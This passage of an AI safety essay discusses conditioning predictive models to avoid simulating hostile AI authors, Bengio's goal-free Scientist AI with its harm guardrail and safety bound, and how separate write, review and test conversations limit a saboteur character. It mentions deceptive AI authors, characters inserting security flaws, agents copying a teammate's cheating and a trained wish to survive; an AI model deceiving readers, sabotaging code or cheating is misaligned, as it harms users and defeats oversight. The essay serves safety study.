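Hubinger and colleagues accept that a predictor can simulate dangerous characters, and propose avoiding them by choosing carefully what to ask for. They treat a prompt as an observation that the model uses to infer what kind of world produced it. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. After they added that the document was a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction stating that a full solution would follow.

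Asking a predictor for work that is too good can be dangerous. In 1990, a reader of an exceptionally strong chess game would have assumed that people had played it, but by 2022 a computer was a far better guess. Similarly, a model asked to continue a brilliant piece of research may assign a high probability to an AI author, possibly one trying to mislead its readers, and write what that AI would write. This could cause harm even if the model isn't superhuman, just as it would be unsafe to take advice from a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a hostile AI would write.

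Suppose that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile AI already existing in secret, and that such an AI would certainly produce the text in the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives the following results.

| Chance that people would produce the text | Chance that the hostile AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for more than a very capable group of people might do in about five years. They also suggest describing a world in which advanced AI is less likely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. That makes future AIs less likely, but an existing hostile AI could have faked the news. Researchers could divide a large task among many separate prompts, but they couldn't safely use each answer in the next prompt, because two pieces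 of work that each had a 1 in 100 chance would together have a 1 in 10,000 chance, which puts them in the second row of the table.

If it works, this approach prevents a capable predictor from producing a dangerous character. It can also reduce self-fulfilling predictions by describing a world without other predictors. It offers little protection against agents who run simulations, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation.

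The evidence for this approach comes from a few prompts given to old models, and some of it is discouraging. One version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles to be fake when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Asking such a model for research from the future may produce science fiction. The approach also requires a model that still only predicts. Hubinger and colleagues say their safeguards would not apply if later training had turned the model into something else, and reinforcement learning can give a model something like an aim.

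### Choosing the character

AI companies mostly use post-training, rather than the wording of each prompt, to control which character appears and prevent dangerous ones. Experiments such as Anthropic's training on ethical advice provide better evidence for this approach, though the improved behavior doesn't always carry over to new situations.

A well-meaning character can still cause trouble. In Veedrac's story, the character who suggests the program is helpful and truthful, but it would also need the judgement to see that a program that keeps writing and running new programs is a risky way to get paperclips. An honest character might tell the bank's customers that the chance of failure is 99 per cent, since the forecast would turn out to be accurate.

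### A predictor that plays no character

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid characters altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system with no goals that would help with research or act as a check on AI agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the design and give a mathematical argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

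Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true instead of continuing a text. Before training, another part of the system rewrites most of the data as records of who said what. If a bank's spokesman claims in a press release that the bank is safe, the data would record that he made the claim and when. The Predictor then has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, "the bank is safe", which might explain why he made the claim. An ordinary language model would continue the press release in the spokesman's voice. Training on a passage in which somebody begs not to die should likewise teach the Predictor about that person without giving it a wish to survive.

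Bengio and colleagues also require consequence-invariant training. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody may reward it or choose between versions of it based on what its predictions cause. People can add the observed effects of a prediction to the data for a new model, but not to the data for the current training run.

For self-fulfilling predictions, the Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast is published. A separate program, which people can inspect, then chooses among the consistent forecasts, meaning those that would come true if published. In the bank example, both 10 and 99 per cent would be consistent, and the program's designers could tell it to prefer the less harmful forecast. Sometimes no forecast is consistent, for example if drivers avoid any road where the model predicts a traffic jam. The program then picks the forecast closest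 to coming true. This prevents the model from choosing a convenient future, but people still have to decide which futures are better.

The complete system may still act. Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents that use the Predictor, which would also serve as a guardrail by estimating how much an action raises the odds of a specified harm compared with doing nothing. The system would refuse the action if the increase was too large. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the action and 1 in 100 with it, the odds rise about a hundredfold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and argues that predictions about such actions need to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

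The safety argument asks how likely training is to produce a Predictor that is dangerous even with the guardrail in place. Its main result is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized Predictors with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

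Bengio and colleagues prove this inequality, but they argue that C and R are small without measuring them. They think R is tiny because a serious plot would require the Predictor to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. If a plot needed 20 such errors and each had an independent 1 in 10 chance, only one Predictor in 10^20 would make them all. But errors are often connected, and a single false belief, such as that a certain virus is harmless, could cause all 20. The size of R therefore depends on how neural networks go wrong, which the proof does not settle. Bengio and colleagues also list requirements for the program that rewrites the data, but have not supplied a finished algorithm.

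The design does not remove the problem of malign priors. The Predictor is supposed to approximate ideal reasoning from a prior and a set of data, which is the kind of reasoning Christiano and Xu worry about. If the ideal gave weight to agents in another universe, a Predictor that matched it perfectly would too. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and the data are neutral, and that the guardrail would work if the Predictor matched the ideal. As a partial defence, they require the system to state the reasons for its predictions in words, so anyone who checks should be able to see if an explanation relies on hidden agents.

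### What a goal-free model is still worth

These problems don't make a goal-free model as dangerous as one with goals of its own. The user in Veedrac's story prevents any harm by not running the program. The model doesn't argue or hide the same code in its next answer, because it has no goal of getting the code run. Veedrac concedes that an intelligent agent that wanted the user to run the code would be much harder to refuse. Hubinger and colleagues expect a pure predictor would never take over the world's computers to make better predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They also think prediction is the easiest objective to give a model reliably, because it is simple.

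Characters also disappear when a conversation ends, and different characters usually want different things. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 produces a character who wants to put a security flaw into a company's software. The company uses separate conversations to write, review and test the code, so the flaw gets through only if all three characters want it to. If the characters arise independently, that will happen once in 10^12 attempts. If the model itself had this aim, it would have it in all three conversations.

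The assumption that the conversations are independent is questionable, since they use the same model and often have similar prompts. Whatever brings out a saboteur in one may do so in others. Characters can also influence one another, as Vaid's agents did when they copied a teammate's cheating. Shared files can keep a character's plans going after its conversation ends.

But all of these connections run through text, which developers can change. They can vary the prompts, limit what agents read from one another and delete old notes. Similarly, removing a few cells can stop a glider gun without changing the rule. If the goal were in the model's parameters, deleting text would not remove it. Developers would have to retrain the model, and might not be able to tell whether the goal was gone.
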